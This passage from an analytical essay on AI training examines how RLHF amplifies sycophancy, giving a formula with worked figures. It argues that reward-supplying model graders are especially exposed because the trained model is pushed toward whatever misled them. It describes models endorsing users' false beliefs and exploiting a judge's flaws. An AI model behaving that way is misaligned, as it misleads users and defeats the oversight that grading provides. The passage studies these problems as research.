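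Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a modest preference can produce a large change in behaviour. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers endorse a user's false belief, and that these answers always earn *d* more reward than answers that correct it. After training, the share is

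$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta d}}{p\,e^{\beta d} + 1 - p}.$$

If *p* is 20% and the raters' preference *d* is 1, the share rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 83% when β is 3. Training amplifies this preference but doesn't create it, since the share stays at 20% when *d* is zero. The same calculation applies to a model judge and any feature it overrates.

The objection that human raters have the same problem is therefore largely right. Using a person as the grader may not remove the fixed judge, because developers commonly fit a reward model to people's comparisons and train against that. Direct human grading has some practical advantages. People differ and can report a suspicious pattern, while a frozen judge has the same flaws in every verdict. Experiments by Carro and colleagues suggest that people may also benefit more from hearing a critic.

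A second objection is that ordinary assistants are also trained on approval. That training changes how the assistant responds, and may make it more susceptible by inclining it to agree with users, but it doesn't change the messages users send. Leaving deliberate attacks aside, most users are asking for help, and no algorithm adjusts their next message towards whatever misled the assistant last time. When a grader supplies rewards, however, the model it grades is adjusted after every batch towards whatever misled the grader.

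The grader's role is special because of what the model reads, which is the output of another model trained against it. These experiments don't measure whether judging itself also makes the model easier to mislead. Researchers could test this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solutions from late in Kenton and colleagues' baseline training run, presented as another model's earlier attempts, then asking it to solve the problems itself and counting how often it repeats the wrong answer.

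A judge that scores finished models for a public ranking is less exposed to the effects of training than one that supplies rewards, but it can still be affected. GPT-4.1 supplied no rewards to Liu and colleagues' model, but it received answers that training had shaped to please a different judge.
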